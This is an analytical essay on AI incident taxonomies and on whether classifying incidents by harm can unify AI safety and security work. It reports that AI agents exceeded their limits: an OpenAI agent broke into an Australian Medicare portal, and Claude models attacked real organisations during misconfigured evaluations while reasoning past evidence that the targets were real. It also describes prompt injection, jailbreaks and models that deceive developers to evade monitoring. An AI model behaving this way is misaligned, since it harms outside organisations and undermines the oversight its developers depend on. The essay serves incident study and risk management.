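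Annotators also mark each label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they consider it only probable. In the first batch of 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, just over half of the labels were "potential". Annotators gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 failures, partly because failures can combine. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is now "generalization failure" (68 incidents), in which a model performs poorly on cases unlike those it learned from, followed by "unsafe exposure or access" (47).

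GMF has no field for an attacker. Bieringer and colleagues designed their taxonomy for attacks, after asking twelve experts what they would want in a report. Their definition of an AI security incident combines two existing ones. The event must both affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to one of the OECD's four kinds of harm.

A vulnerability record describes the model and its version, where its data, weights and code came from, the kind of attack, and the target. A linked incident record covers who had access to what, which defences failed, what the attacker intended, the harm, and whether other systems could suffer the same attack. One vulnerability can be linked to many incidents, and one incident to many vulnerabilities, as in the chains of events that NIST describes. Harm is only one field, alongside the details an engineer would need to fix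 the problem.

ETSI, a European standards body, chose the taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard. The taxonomy doesn't yet cover AI agents, so it wouldn't include the retailer's leak, but Bieringer and colleagues are working on an extension with another 20 experts.

### The Air Canada chatbot, with and without an attacker

A small case shows how these schemes differ. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

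In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which consisted of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Moffatt's case clearly meets three of CSET's four elements. Moffatt is an identifiable person, the financial loss is tangible and did occur, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The fourth element, the involvement of an AI system, is uncertain because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. If it chose its answers from a fixed script, CSET's definition would exclude the case.

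The same gap affects GMF. The goal is clearly "chatbot", but the technology could be either a transformer (the design behind today's language models) or "conditional logic" (hand-written rules). GMF has labels for both, and an annotator should mark each as "potential".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* page has only automatically assigned MIT labels: false or misleading information (3.1), caused by AI, unintentional, and after deployment. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) classes the case as an incident with economic and reputational harm. The CSET and GMF labels in the table below come from applying the published definitions to the case.

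If an outsider had broken into the system that stores the chatbot's reference text and added the 90-day rule, Moffatt would have read the same sentence and lost the same money.

| Scheme | As it happened | If an attacker had planted the text |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm event: financial loss (an AI harm only if the chatbot counts as AI) | No change |
| OECD | Incident; economic and reputational harm | No change |
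| GMF goal and technology | Chatbot; transformer or conditional logic | No change |
| GMF failure | Misinformation generation hazard (potential) | Unsafe exposure or access |
| MIT Causal Taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | 3.1 False or misleading information | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| AI security incident taxonomy | Outside its scope: no attacker | Security incident: loss of integrity, harm to property |

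The two schemes that record only the harm have the same entry in both columns. An analyst who searched CSET's labels for financial losses would find both versions of the case, but couldn't tell from the harm labels which involved a badly maintained chatbot and which a break-in.

Some of the other changes are debatable. MIT's definition of 3.1 covers systems that "inadvertently" spread false information, and a chatbot that repeats a planted rule still does so inadvertently, so a coder could defend keeping the label. The timing would change to pre-deployment if the attacker had tampered with the chatbot's training data before launch.

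The distinction between error and attack is less clear than it seems. Bieringer and colleagues use ISO's definition of integrity, the "property of accuracy and completeness". The original answer was inaccurate, so it might already count as a loss of integrity if the definition is read literally. They also record the attacker's malicious intent to confirm that an incident concerns security.

### When harm triggers a legal duty

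Legislators use harm to decide which events a company must report, and how fast. The EU AI Act does this through its definition of a "serious incident", and Article 73 sets the deadline for reporting by the kind of harm, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

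Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems. The deadlines may therefore not bind many companies yet.

Near misses don't count as serious incidents, and Moffatt's $650.88 loss almost certainly wouldn't either, whether or not an attacker caused it. If the retailer's leak counted as a breach of fundamental-rights law and its agent were a high-risk system, the retailer would have 15 days to report the leak.

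California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". Three of its four kinds require harm:

- someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury

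The fourth type of critical safety incident doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

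Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights doesn't trigger the first item until somebody is hurt, although a security team would call it a serious breach on the day it happened. By contrast, a deceptive model can trigger the fourth item before anyone is harmed.

### How far to trust the labels

The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes side by side, on the principle that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The MIT labels cover the most incidents, with 988 counted on the database's *MIT* page, about two thirds of the roughly 1,500 it now holds.

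Software produced all of the MIT labels, and some of them have changed. The Air Canada case is now under false information, but an older test copy of the AI Incident Database has it under lack of capability or robustness (7.3). Both labels are reasonable, since an unreliable chatbot gave a false answer, but someone filtering for misinformation would have found the case only after the change. Between an earlier count by the AI Incident Database and the current one, incidents under malicious use rose from 157 to 283, while those under AI system failures fell from 270 to 261. New reports can only add to a count, so the software, or someone correcting it, probably moved some cases.

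The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on the same labels. It adds severity scores for ten kinds of harm adapted from CSET, and a confidence rating for each classification. The rating helps users spot doubtful cases, but it doesn't measure how often a human coder would agree with the label.

The best figures for agreement between people come from Bieringer and colleagues. Three of them labelled the same five incidents and measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that coders share by the number of different labels they used in total. If one coder chose A, B and C and another chose B, C and D, the index would be 2/4, or 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. That is fairly good, but five incidents are very few, and the coders had helped design the scheme. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was around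 0.55, though newer models may do better.

The coders disagreed most about harm. Bieringer and colleagues attribute this to two of the three having less background in the subject, and conclude that harm fields need written guidelines. CSET had guidelines and gave each incident to two annotators. Its annotators identified death most consistently, but still often disagreed about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so fans at home missed much of the match. Annotators could reasonably see this as distress to the fans or the referee, or as no harm at all.

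These disagreements affect whether harm categories could give different professions a common language. The categories seem to work best for deaths, injuries and financial losses, which people already count in much the same way. They work least well for discrimination, misinformation and rights violations, where a shared vocabulary would be most useful.

The sources also cause problems that better labelling can't fix. In March 2023, over 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English. Journalists write about what is newsworthy, and developers seldom publish how their systems work, so technical details are scarce. Failures that companies catch before release rarely appear, and only 22 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels have "pre-deployment" as their timing.

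The press also reports events, so it can miss harms that happen gradually. The MIT domains for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harm contain 26% of the risks in the MIT repository, but they seem to account for only about 40 incidents, or 4%, in the AI Incident Database. This is probably because a slow decline in the quality of jobs rarely produces a news story that anyone can file as an incident, though it may instead be that people worry too much about inequality and dependence on AI.

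Companies' own records could fill some of these gaps, though they are incomplete too. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common set of fields, including severity, so that users could at least combine existing databases.

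### What people did after the harm

Incident reports often describe how someone responded, so they may provide evidence on countermeasures. In March 2026 Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every action that an article described as a response, and found at least one in 6,893 of the articles.

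Popchanovska and colleagues compared these actions with MIT's list of mitigations, which is separate from its two classifications of risk. The MIT team had compiled the list from 13 published frameworks and sorted it into 23 subcategories, such as model security, access management and staged deployment. Many of the actions in the news fitted none of these, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories. Two of the nine, incident investigation, and training and support, went under MIT's existing headings. The other seven went under four new ones: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial.

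GPT-5-mini then gave each article up to five labels, 23,994 in total. Of these, 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion because they divide those 9,629 labels by the other 14,365.

The Air Canada case alone would fall under all four new headings. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which counts as denial. A tribunal ruled against the airline, and the passenger received compensation. The only step that changed the system was the company's suspension of the chatbot, reported by Popchanovska and colleagues.

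The published frameworks list what organisations should do to prevent harm, and the news articles show what people do once it has happened, so a large mismatch is unsurprising. Much of what falls outside MIT's list isn't mitigation in the ordinary sense. Denying responsibility, for example, doesn't make another incident less likely. The model even recorded an apology from YouTube as a response to disturbing videos on its app for children.

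The 40% is also uncertain. It is based on articles rather than incidents, so a scandal that many newspapers cover can count many times. Security controls are probably undercounted, because lawsuits and withdrawals make news but companies usually don't announce that they have tightened access permissions. The researchers checked 300 of the labelled texts by hand and revised their prompts until they were satisfied, but they don't report an error rate. Different prompts changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%, so the model is consistent, though it could be making the same mistakes each time.

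Despite the study's title, the data can't show which responses work. That would require following the same systems after each response and recording whether the harm came back.

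## Whether sorting by harm unites safety and security

Slattery and colleagues hope the MIT repository will help governments set global standards by providing "a common language and criteria for discussing AI risks". A company's safety and security staff could use a common language too. The argument that a list of harms would give them one has two premises:

1. The same harm can come from an accident, from misuse, from an attack, or from something an AI system does on its own.
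2. The people harmed, and the people answerable for the harm, care about the outcome whatever anyone intended.

If both are true, one list of harms should be able to serve both teams.

Sorting by harm suits the retailer's leak, since the harm to the customer is the same whether the agent confused two people with the same name or obeyed a planted instruction. If the safety team logs one case as a matching error and the security team logs the other as prompt injection, nobody may notice that the same inbox has leaked addresses twice. Under a shared heading such as "loss of privacy", the two records would appear together.

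In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe safety work as trying to stop a system from harming the world around it, and security work as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. An attacker who breaks a security property can make the system misbehave in ways that hurt people, which is a reason to expect both fields to be concerned with the same harms.

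However, "serve" could mean that a list helps both teams describe, count and rank problems together, or that it helps each team do its own work. The two premises support the first meaning much better than the second.

### Which harms have mixed causes

Slattery and colleagues' 2025 preprint allows a rough test of the claim that one harm can have many causes. For each of 24 subdomains, it gives the share of risk descriptions that attribute the risk to a human or an AI system, acting intentionally or not. The table shows seven of these subdomains. The remaining descriptions in each subdomain leave the entity or the intent unclear, or name some other cause.

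| Subdomain | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 12% | 9% | 2% | 39% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 8% | 16% | 5% | 13% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 3% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 2% | 0% | 5% | 66% |
| 4.3 Fraud and scams | 75% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 67% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
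| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 1% | 4% | 49% | 7% |

Privacy comes close to being a category that unites safety and security. Writers most often attribute privacy loss to accidents by AI systems, but they also attribute it to careless people and to people acting on purpose. Safety engineers and security engineers would both find some of their own work in this category.

Only 3% of the descriptions of discrimination involve a person acting on purpose, so a security engineer would find little relevant there. Most descriptions of fraud do involve someone acting on purpose. A company could put both headings on a joint list, but in practice each would belong to a different team, so the list would do little to unite safety and security.

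Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) is not a fair counterexample, though it seems the clearest one, because the heading describes a weakness and a mechanism rather than a harm. An attack also requires an attacker by definition, while a case where the retailer's agent mixes up two customers goes under privacy. The high share of deliberate human action under 2.2 therefore partly reflects how the MIT team drew the boundary.

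The table is also a limited test because it records whether someone acted on purpose, not whether someone attacked. For example, 38% of the descriptions of concentrated power (6.1) are classed as human and intentional, but presumably most of these are about companies and governments rather than hackers.

The numbers are also small, since privacy accounts for only about 70 descriptions and 12% of those is about eight. Like the repository's other percentages, these count descriptions in the literature, not actual incidents. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a wide spread of causes may mean the risk is complex, or only that the literature describes it less consistently.

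For privacy and security, the column with the fewest entries is the one for AI systems that act intentionally. It contains 2% of the privacy descriptions, probably a single entry, and none of the security descriptions. Several real cases of such intentional action occurred in 2026.

### Break-ins with no malicious human

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) recounts the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The government said the agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,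 that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

The next month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the intrusion reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face did not at first know whether customer data was affected.

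This led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into three real organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

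All of these fit badly into an attacker-based list, whose headings are usually criminals, hostile states, insiders and the like. None of those was involved. NIST's four classes of threat source are broader but still don't fit well. "Adversarial" is wrong because no adversary meant any harm. "Accidental" is partly right, since someone made an error in setting up Anthropic's tests, but it omits the many hours that the models then spent breaking in. "Structural" covers software that fails, whereas this software, if anything, did its task too well. MITRE ATLAS doesn't fit either, because it covers attacks on AI systems and the attackers here were AI systems.

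A list of harms works better, because an analyst can record the damage without deciding what kind of attacker an AI agent is. The MIT intent category falls somewhere in between. The labels in the last column below follow its definition, which depends on whether the outcome was expected.

| Incident | Entry on a list of harms | MIT intent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Exposure of non-public government files; no known harm to patients | Intentional for the agent, unintentional for OpenAI |
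| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Exposure of internal datasets and credentials | Probably the same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Exposure of a company's credentials and user data; deleted records | Intentional: the model recognised a real company and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful code on 15 outside systems; exposure of a security company's credentials and database | Unintentional if the model believed it was in a simulation |
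| Anthropic research model | Break-in at one company | Unintentional until the model recognised the target as real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Break-ins at outside organisations | Unclear: Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

The entry for Mythos 5 depends on what the model believed, and Anthropic changed its view on this. On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend). The model had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this.

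Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task, which it calls recklessness.

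Between July and September, the damage to the security company stayed the same, while the best label for intent became much less certain. This stability is an advantage of sorting by harm. But the harm entries weren't completely stable, since the deleted records in the Opus 4.7 case appear only in the later account.

The Domain Taxonomy also fits these cases poorly. "Cyberattacks" (4.2) belongs to the domain for malicious actors, and these cases involved none. "Security vulnerabilities" (2.2) concerns weaknesses in AI systems, but the Medicare portal was an ordinary website. "AI pursuing its own goals" (7.1) is defined broadly enough to include recklessness, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. A coder would still have to pick one of these or choose privacy.

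These incidents do provide some of the best support for a common language. The Medicare breach is a safety problem for OpenAI, because its own system damaged something outside the company, and a security problem for Services Australia, because an outsider got in. The two organisations would need to describe the event to each other, and they can most easily agree on what happened to the files.

### Whether the people affected care about intent

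Intent seems to matter little in the first hours and days of a response. Services Australia began confirming and repairing the weakness soon after it read OpenAI's email, and it would presumably have done the same for a warning about a criminal. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

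Intent still matters to victims because it affects what they should do next. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A company can work with a careless partner on a repair, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI, but it would be unwise to share the same details with a thief who might come back.

People held responsible for a harm have even more reason to care how it happened. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law, noting that liability for AI is unsettled. One installs no safeguards, and its model hurts someone. The other follows best practice, but a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards and causes the same harm. A court might hold the first company liable but find that the user's action broke the causal link between the second company and the harm.

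Australia may reduce this difference. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would presumably hold a company responsible for a breach it did not intend. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

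The premise about outcomes holds fairly well for containing a harm and helping the people it hurts. It is weaker for deciding who pays, and weakest for preventing the next case.

### Averages and worst cases

One objection to a shared list is that it invites people to compare numbers that don't mean the same thing. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault which occurs by accident once in a million times might work every time for an attacker who controls the conditions. They express the difference as two optimisation problems, which in simplified form are:

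Safety means choosing the design with the lowest average loss over the situations it will ordinarily meet, while security means choosing the design with the lowest maximum loss over the attacks an adversary could choose.

The same design can do well on a safety test and terribly on a security test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives the example of a test in which GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the adversarial pressure rose. The average of 45% doesn't show how much the rate depends on that pressure. Suppose a retailer's safety team records "one leak in 50,000 replies" under loss of privacy, and its security team finds a message that causes a leak every time. A manager who sorts the list by frequency, using the safety team's figure, will rank the leaks too low.

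Safety and security can still share a list of harms, even though this objection is right about averages. Each harm can have two figures, one for ordinary use and one for the worst attack that testers have found. Qi and colleagues recommend judging measures separately for these two conditions. Safety training clearly reduces accidental harm from language models, even though attackers can get past it. A company that judged it only by the attacks might drop a cheap measure that works for most users.

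The agent cases complicate the division between the two figures because both agents kept looking for a way in with no adversary behind them. When the OpenAI agent failed at the health institute, it moved on to Medicare, which NIST calls "threat shifting" when attackers do it. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets after failing to reach its assigned one.

Past failure rates are a poor predictor of how such an agent will behave. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the simulation may not predict real behaviour, but the results suggest that safety teams should look for worst cases too when they test agents, even if nobody is attacking.

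### Two professions and one list

Finding out how someone could break a system is a different job from finding out how often it goes wrong. Threat modelling, in which analysts work out what an opponent would try, takes different skills from quality assurance, in which testers check a product against its requirements. Qi and colleagues observe that aviation handles safety and security separately. Safety rules cover aircraft standards and operating procedures, while security relies on measures such as passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors.

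When safety and security share one heading, the smaller of the two can be overlooked. The US regulator for medical devices already had a framework for managing risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues also counted words in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models. "Safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of the models. The word count is crude evidence, but the medical device case is harder to dismiss because fixing the problem took a law.

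One reply is that safety and security teams can use the same list of harms while doing different work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats the two as distinct disciplines but still recommends a single framework for managing risk. It calls for testing and monitoring that cover both kinds of failure, and for teams that include safety engineers, security experts, lawyers and social scientists. Anthropic's response to its incidents also combined safety and security work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) puts both in one programme, and the September assessment mentions hardened test environments and stricter rules for outside partners alongside more training on how models should behave.

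The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an existing attempt to put different professions' concerns side by side. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, it sorts the effects of a flaw into security, ethics and performance. Auditors use this view, while developers can sort the same entries by six project stages, from understanding the business need to deployment.

AVID is a shared catalogue, but it keeps security, ethics and performance in separate sections. Model theft and leaky interfaces are under security, and bias and misinformation are under ethics. Physical and psychological safety are under performance, together with accuracy and unreliable data. Some readers may not expect to find safety there. Krawczyk and colleagues say the ethics domain covers "bias and privacy issues", but the matrix they reproduce puts privacy under performance, with entries for techniques such as encryption.

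The retailer's leak could therefore go under security, as an information leak, or under privacy, wherever that category belongs. AVID usefully lets a reader see both headings, but it doesn't make the two teams use the same one. There is also little experience to learn from, because the public site lists only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports of concrete cases.

### Breaches that have hurt nobody yet

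A list of harms may have no category for stolen model weights until somebody is hurt, even though the theft is already a security breach. California's SB 53 has the same gap.

Qi and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They argue that the safeguard is itself a property worth protecting, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the model's answers are useless. They are replying to critics who say jailbreaks hardly matter because the models of 2024 gave naive and impractical answers when jailbroken into explaining how to build a bomb. Studying such failures early prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers may be more dangerous.

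Databases that sort by harm can record cases like this. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive warned that people could trick the company's ChatGPT agent into revealing private information. In the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) labels the news a hazard because the risk was credible but no harm had occurred. CSET's "harm issue" serves a similar purpose. The theft of model weights arguably has a victim anyway, since the developer has lost control of something it paid a great deal to make.

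A list of harms can cover security events such as the theft of model weights if it also includes hazards, but it is then no longer a list of harms alone. Someone has to decide which hazards are serious enough to include, which requires knowing about mechanisms and weaknesses. The entry for stolen weights would also be misleading if it recorded only the developer's financial loss, because the people most at risk might be strangers attacked by someone who later uses the model.

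The Medicare breach is another hard case. According to OpenAI, no patient lost anything, so the breach would be a minor entry in a strict list of harms. It still led to a government review and plans for legislation. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Because these terms describe what an AI system does, a company could have to report such behaviour before anyone is hurt. Reporting under the serious-incident rule in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, depends on the harm.

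### The same words with different assumptions

Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). Qi and colleagues explain that this mattered when the United States considered helping other countries protect nuclear weapons. American officials could share safety techniques fairly easily, but sharing security techniques might reveal weaknesses in their own systems, so the two sides had to be very clear about which they were discussing. An international agreement on "AI safety" could cause the same confusion, especially if one country assumes that it covers attackers and another doesn't.

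"Intentional" can also mean different things within one language. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said that the Medicare breach was unintentional, which is a statement about the company's intent. A coder using MIT's definition could still correctly label the agent's action intentional, and a lawyer might mean something else by the word.

The divide between AI ethics and AI safety is separate from the one between safety and security, but it shows how little contact fields with overlapping concerns can have. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyses 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper for how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. On these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". The rest were classed as "compartmentalised coexistence" (72 papers),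 "critical bridging" (59) or "radical confrontation" (32).

The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but someone who writes about a better way to measure bias in hiring software may have no reason to discuss rogue AI.

The more relevant result is compartmentalised coexistence, in which groups attend the same conferences and standards meetings but divide up the work without asking how the parts interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say this gives "an appearance of unity without substantive integration", and that problems belonging to both fields can go unaddressed. A shared list of harms could easily produce the same result. The retailer's two teams might both accept "loss of privacy" as a heading, with one listing mixed-up records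 under it and the other listing planted messages. Both might fail to ask why the lookup tool returns any customer's record to anyone, a flaw that contributes to both problems.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting from problems that both communities already work on, but don't propose merging the communities or their values. They find that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. The lookup tool would be a good place for safety and security teams to start, though it wouldn't appear on a list of harms.

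## Why a harm category does not identify a control

Lists of harms don't include the flaw in the retailer's lookup tool because they record what people lost, not what caused the loss. Controls that prevent leaks mostly act on the cause, so anyone choosing a control needs to get that information from another source.

### From harm to mechanism to control

Getting from a harm to a control takes two steps. One relation links each harm to the mechanisms that can cause it, and another links each mechanism to the controls that act on it. The candidate controls for a harm are therefore the union of the controls for all its mechanisms:

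> candidates(harm) = controls(mechanism 1) ∪ controls(mechanism 2) ∪ … ∪ controls(mechanism n)

A control belongs to this set if it acts on at least one mechanism that can cause the harm. Someone who knows only that a leak occurred can't rule out any control in the set, because each would be a sensible response to some leak. Learning that the leak came from mechanism 2 leaves only controls(mechanism 2). A list of harms that omits mechanisms therefore can't narrow the candidates, however carefully the harms are defined.

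More research makes the set larger, if anything. Each newly discovered way of leaking an address adds controls to the union and removes none.

A harm category does narrow the choice of controls. Loss of privacy and injury by a robot arm have very different candidate controls, so an engineer who knows which harm to worry about can skip most of the catalogue. Knowledge of the system can narrow the choice further. If nobody trained the retailer's model on customer records, it can't have memorised them, and the engineer can rule out the controls against memorised data. But an engineer who rules out controls this way is already reasoning about the mechanisms that cause the harm.

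The harm alone identifies a control in one case, when a single control acts on every mechanism and is good enough. Such a control belongs to the intersection of the sets as well as to their union.

Even a full list of mechanisms only gives the candidates. Ranking them takes two more quantities, which are how often each mechanism causes the harm and how well each control works against it:

> share of cases a control stops = sum over all mechanisms of (share of cases from that mechanism × chance that the control stops it)

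A plain list of harms contains neither.

### A hundred leaks, with invented figures

Suppose investigators work out the cause of each of 100 exposures of personal data. The figures below are invented. Assume each control stops every case in its own row and none in the others.

| How the data got out | Cases (invented) | A control that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty access rule | 40 | Check each request against what the requester may see |
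| Instructions hidden in a document | 30 | Cut the model off from private records while it reads outsiders' text |
| Stolen credentials | 15 | Ask for a second proof of identity at login |
| Memorised training data | 10 | Remove personal data before training |
| Inference from other facts | 5 | Stop the model from guessing private traits |

An engineer who knew the cause of each of the 100 cases could match every case to its control and address them all. If the engineer knows only that personal data was exposed, and has to apply one preventive control to every case, that control can address at most 40. Choosing the best control takes either luck or the middle column of the table, because the phrase "exposure of personal data" doesn't indicate that access rules are the biggest problem. Picking one of the five controls at random would address 20 cases on average.

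A cap on the number of customer records that anyone can open in one session applies to 85 of the cases, because a faulty rule, a hidden instruction and a stolen password all let someone take records from the database. The cap does nothing about memorised or inferred data, which come from the model itself.

The 85 isn't directly comparable with the 40, though, because the cap only limits the loss. With a cap of 20 records, a thief who would have copied 10,000 gets 20, which is 99.8% fewer. The cap wouldn't protect the retailer's customer, since the sender wanted only one record. A patient thief could also copy all 10,000 by opening 500 sessions, so the retailer would need a limit per account or per day as well. Whether the cap is better than the access check depends on how many of the cases are bulk thefts, which the table doesn't show.

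The rows also overlap somewhat. The planted instruction in the retailer's leak worked only because of the flaw in the lookup tool, so tying each lookup to the sender's verified account would have stopped the leak. If the same were true of all 30 cases in that row, one control would cover 70 cases. An engineer would discover this by tracing the steps of each leak rather than by defining the harm better.

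Attackers can also move between rows, as in the "threat shifting" that NIST describes. After the retailer deals with hidden instructions, some of the people behind those 30 cases may turn to stealing passwords.

### What two MIT headings contain

The MIT repository is less tidy than the example, but its headings have the same problem. Under compromise of privacy (2.1), Slattery and colleagues describe models that reproduce names, addresses and medical records from their training data, and models that infer private traits from a user's past conversations. They also mention Samsung employees who gave confidential material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for coding. Intentional cases include designing a chatbot to coax secrets out of people who trust it, and running a membership inference attack, which reveals whether a model's training data included a particular record.

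Removing personal data before training would help prevent a model from reciting it. It would not have helped Samsung, which needed a rule or a technical block on what its staff could send to outside services. The detailed description of 2.1 also leaves out faulty access rules and stolen passwords, which cause 55 of the 100 invented cases. A security engineer who used that description as a checklist would concentrate on the model and could miss the lookup tool.

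Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) covers an even wider range. The MIT AI Risk Initiative currently defines it as exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, development toolchains and hardware, which can lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or unsafe behaviour. The contents listed in the table below come from Slattery and colleagues' longer description. The remedies are common security practice, and several appear as examples on the Initiative's web page about mitigations, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*

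| Listed under 2.2 | What happens | A typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Toolchain flaws | A coding assistant or a software library brings in a weakness | Review generated code; scan and update libraries |
| Outside tools and interfaces | An attacker controls a service that the AI application relies on | Restrict what the service can send and trigger |
| Hardware attacks | An attacker reads secrets from a chip's timing or power use, or flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory | Isolate the machines; use memory that corrects errors |
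| Network attacks on training | Bursts of traffic disrupt computers that are training a model together | Filter traffic; keep spare capacity |
| Altered inputs | Small changes to an input cause a wrong output | Train the model on such inputs |
| Poisoning | An attacker plants examples in the training data | Check where data comes from; remove suspect examples |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times | Verify users; limit and monitor queries |
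| Jailbreaks | A crafted prompt gets the model past its safeguards | Safety training; filters on inputs and outputs |

A prompt filter may help against jailbreaks, but protecting a graphics chip takes a different control, such as error-correcting memory. Different teams also do the work at different times. The data centre operator handles the hardware, the data team deals with poisoning before training, and the product team deals with jailbreaks after launch. Slattery and colleagues code 22% of the risks under 2.2 as arising before deployment and 58% after it, with the rest unclear.

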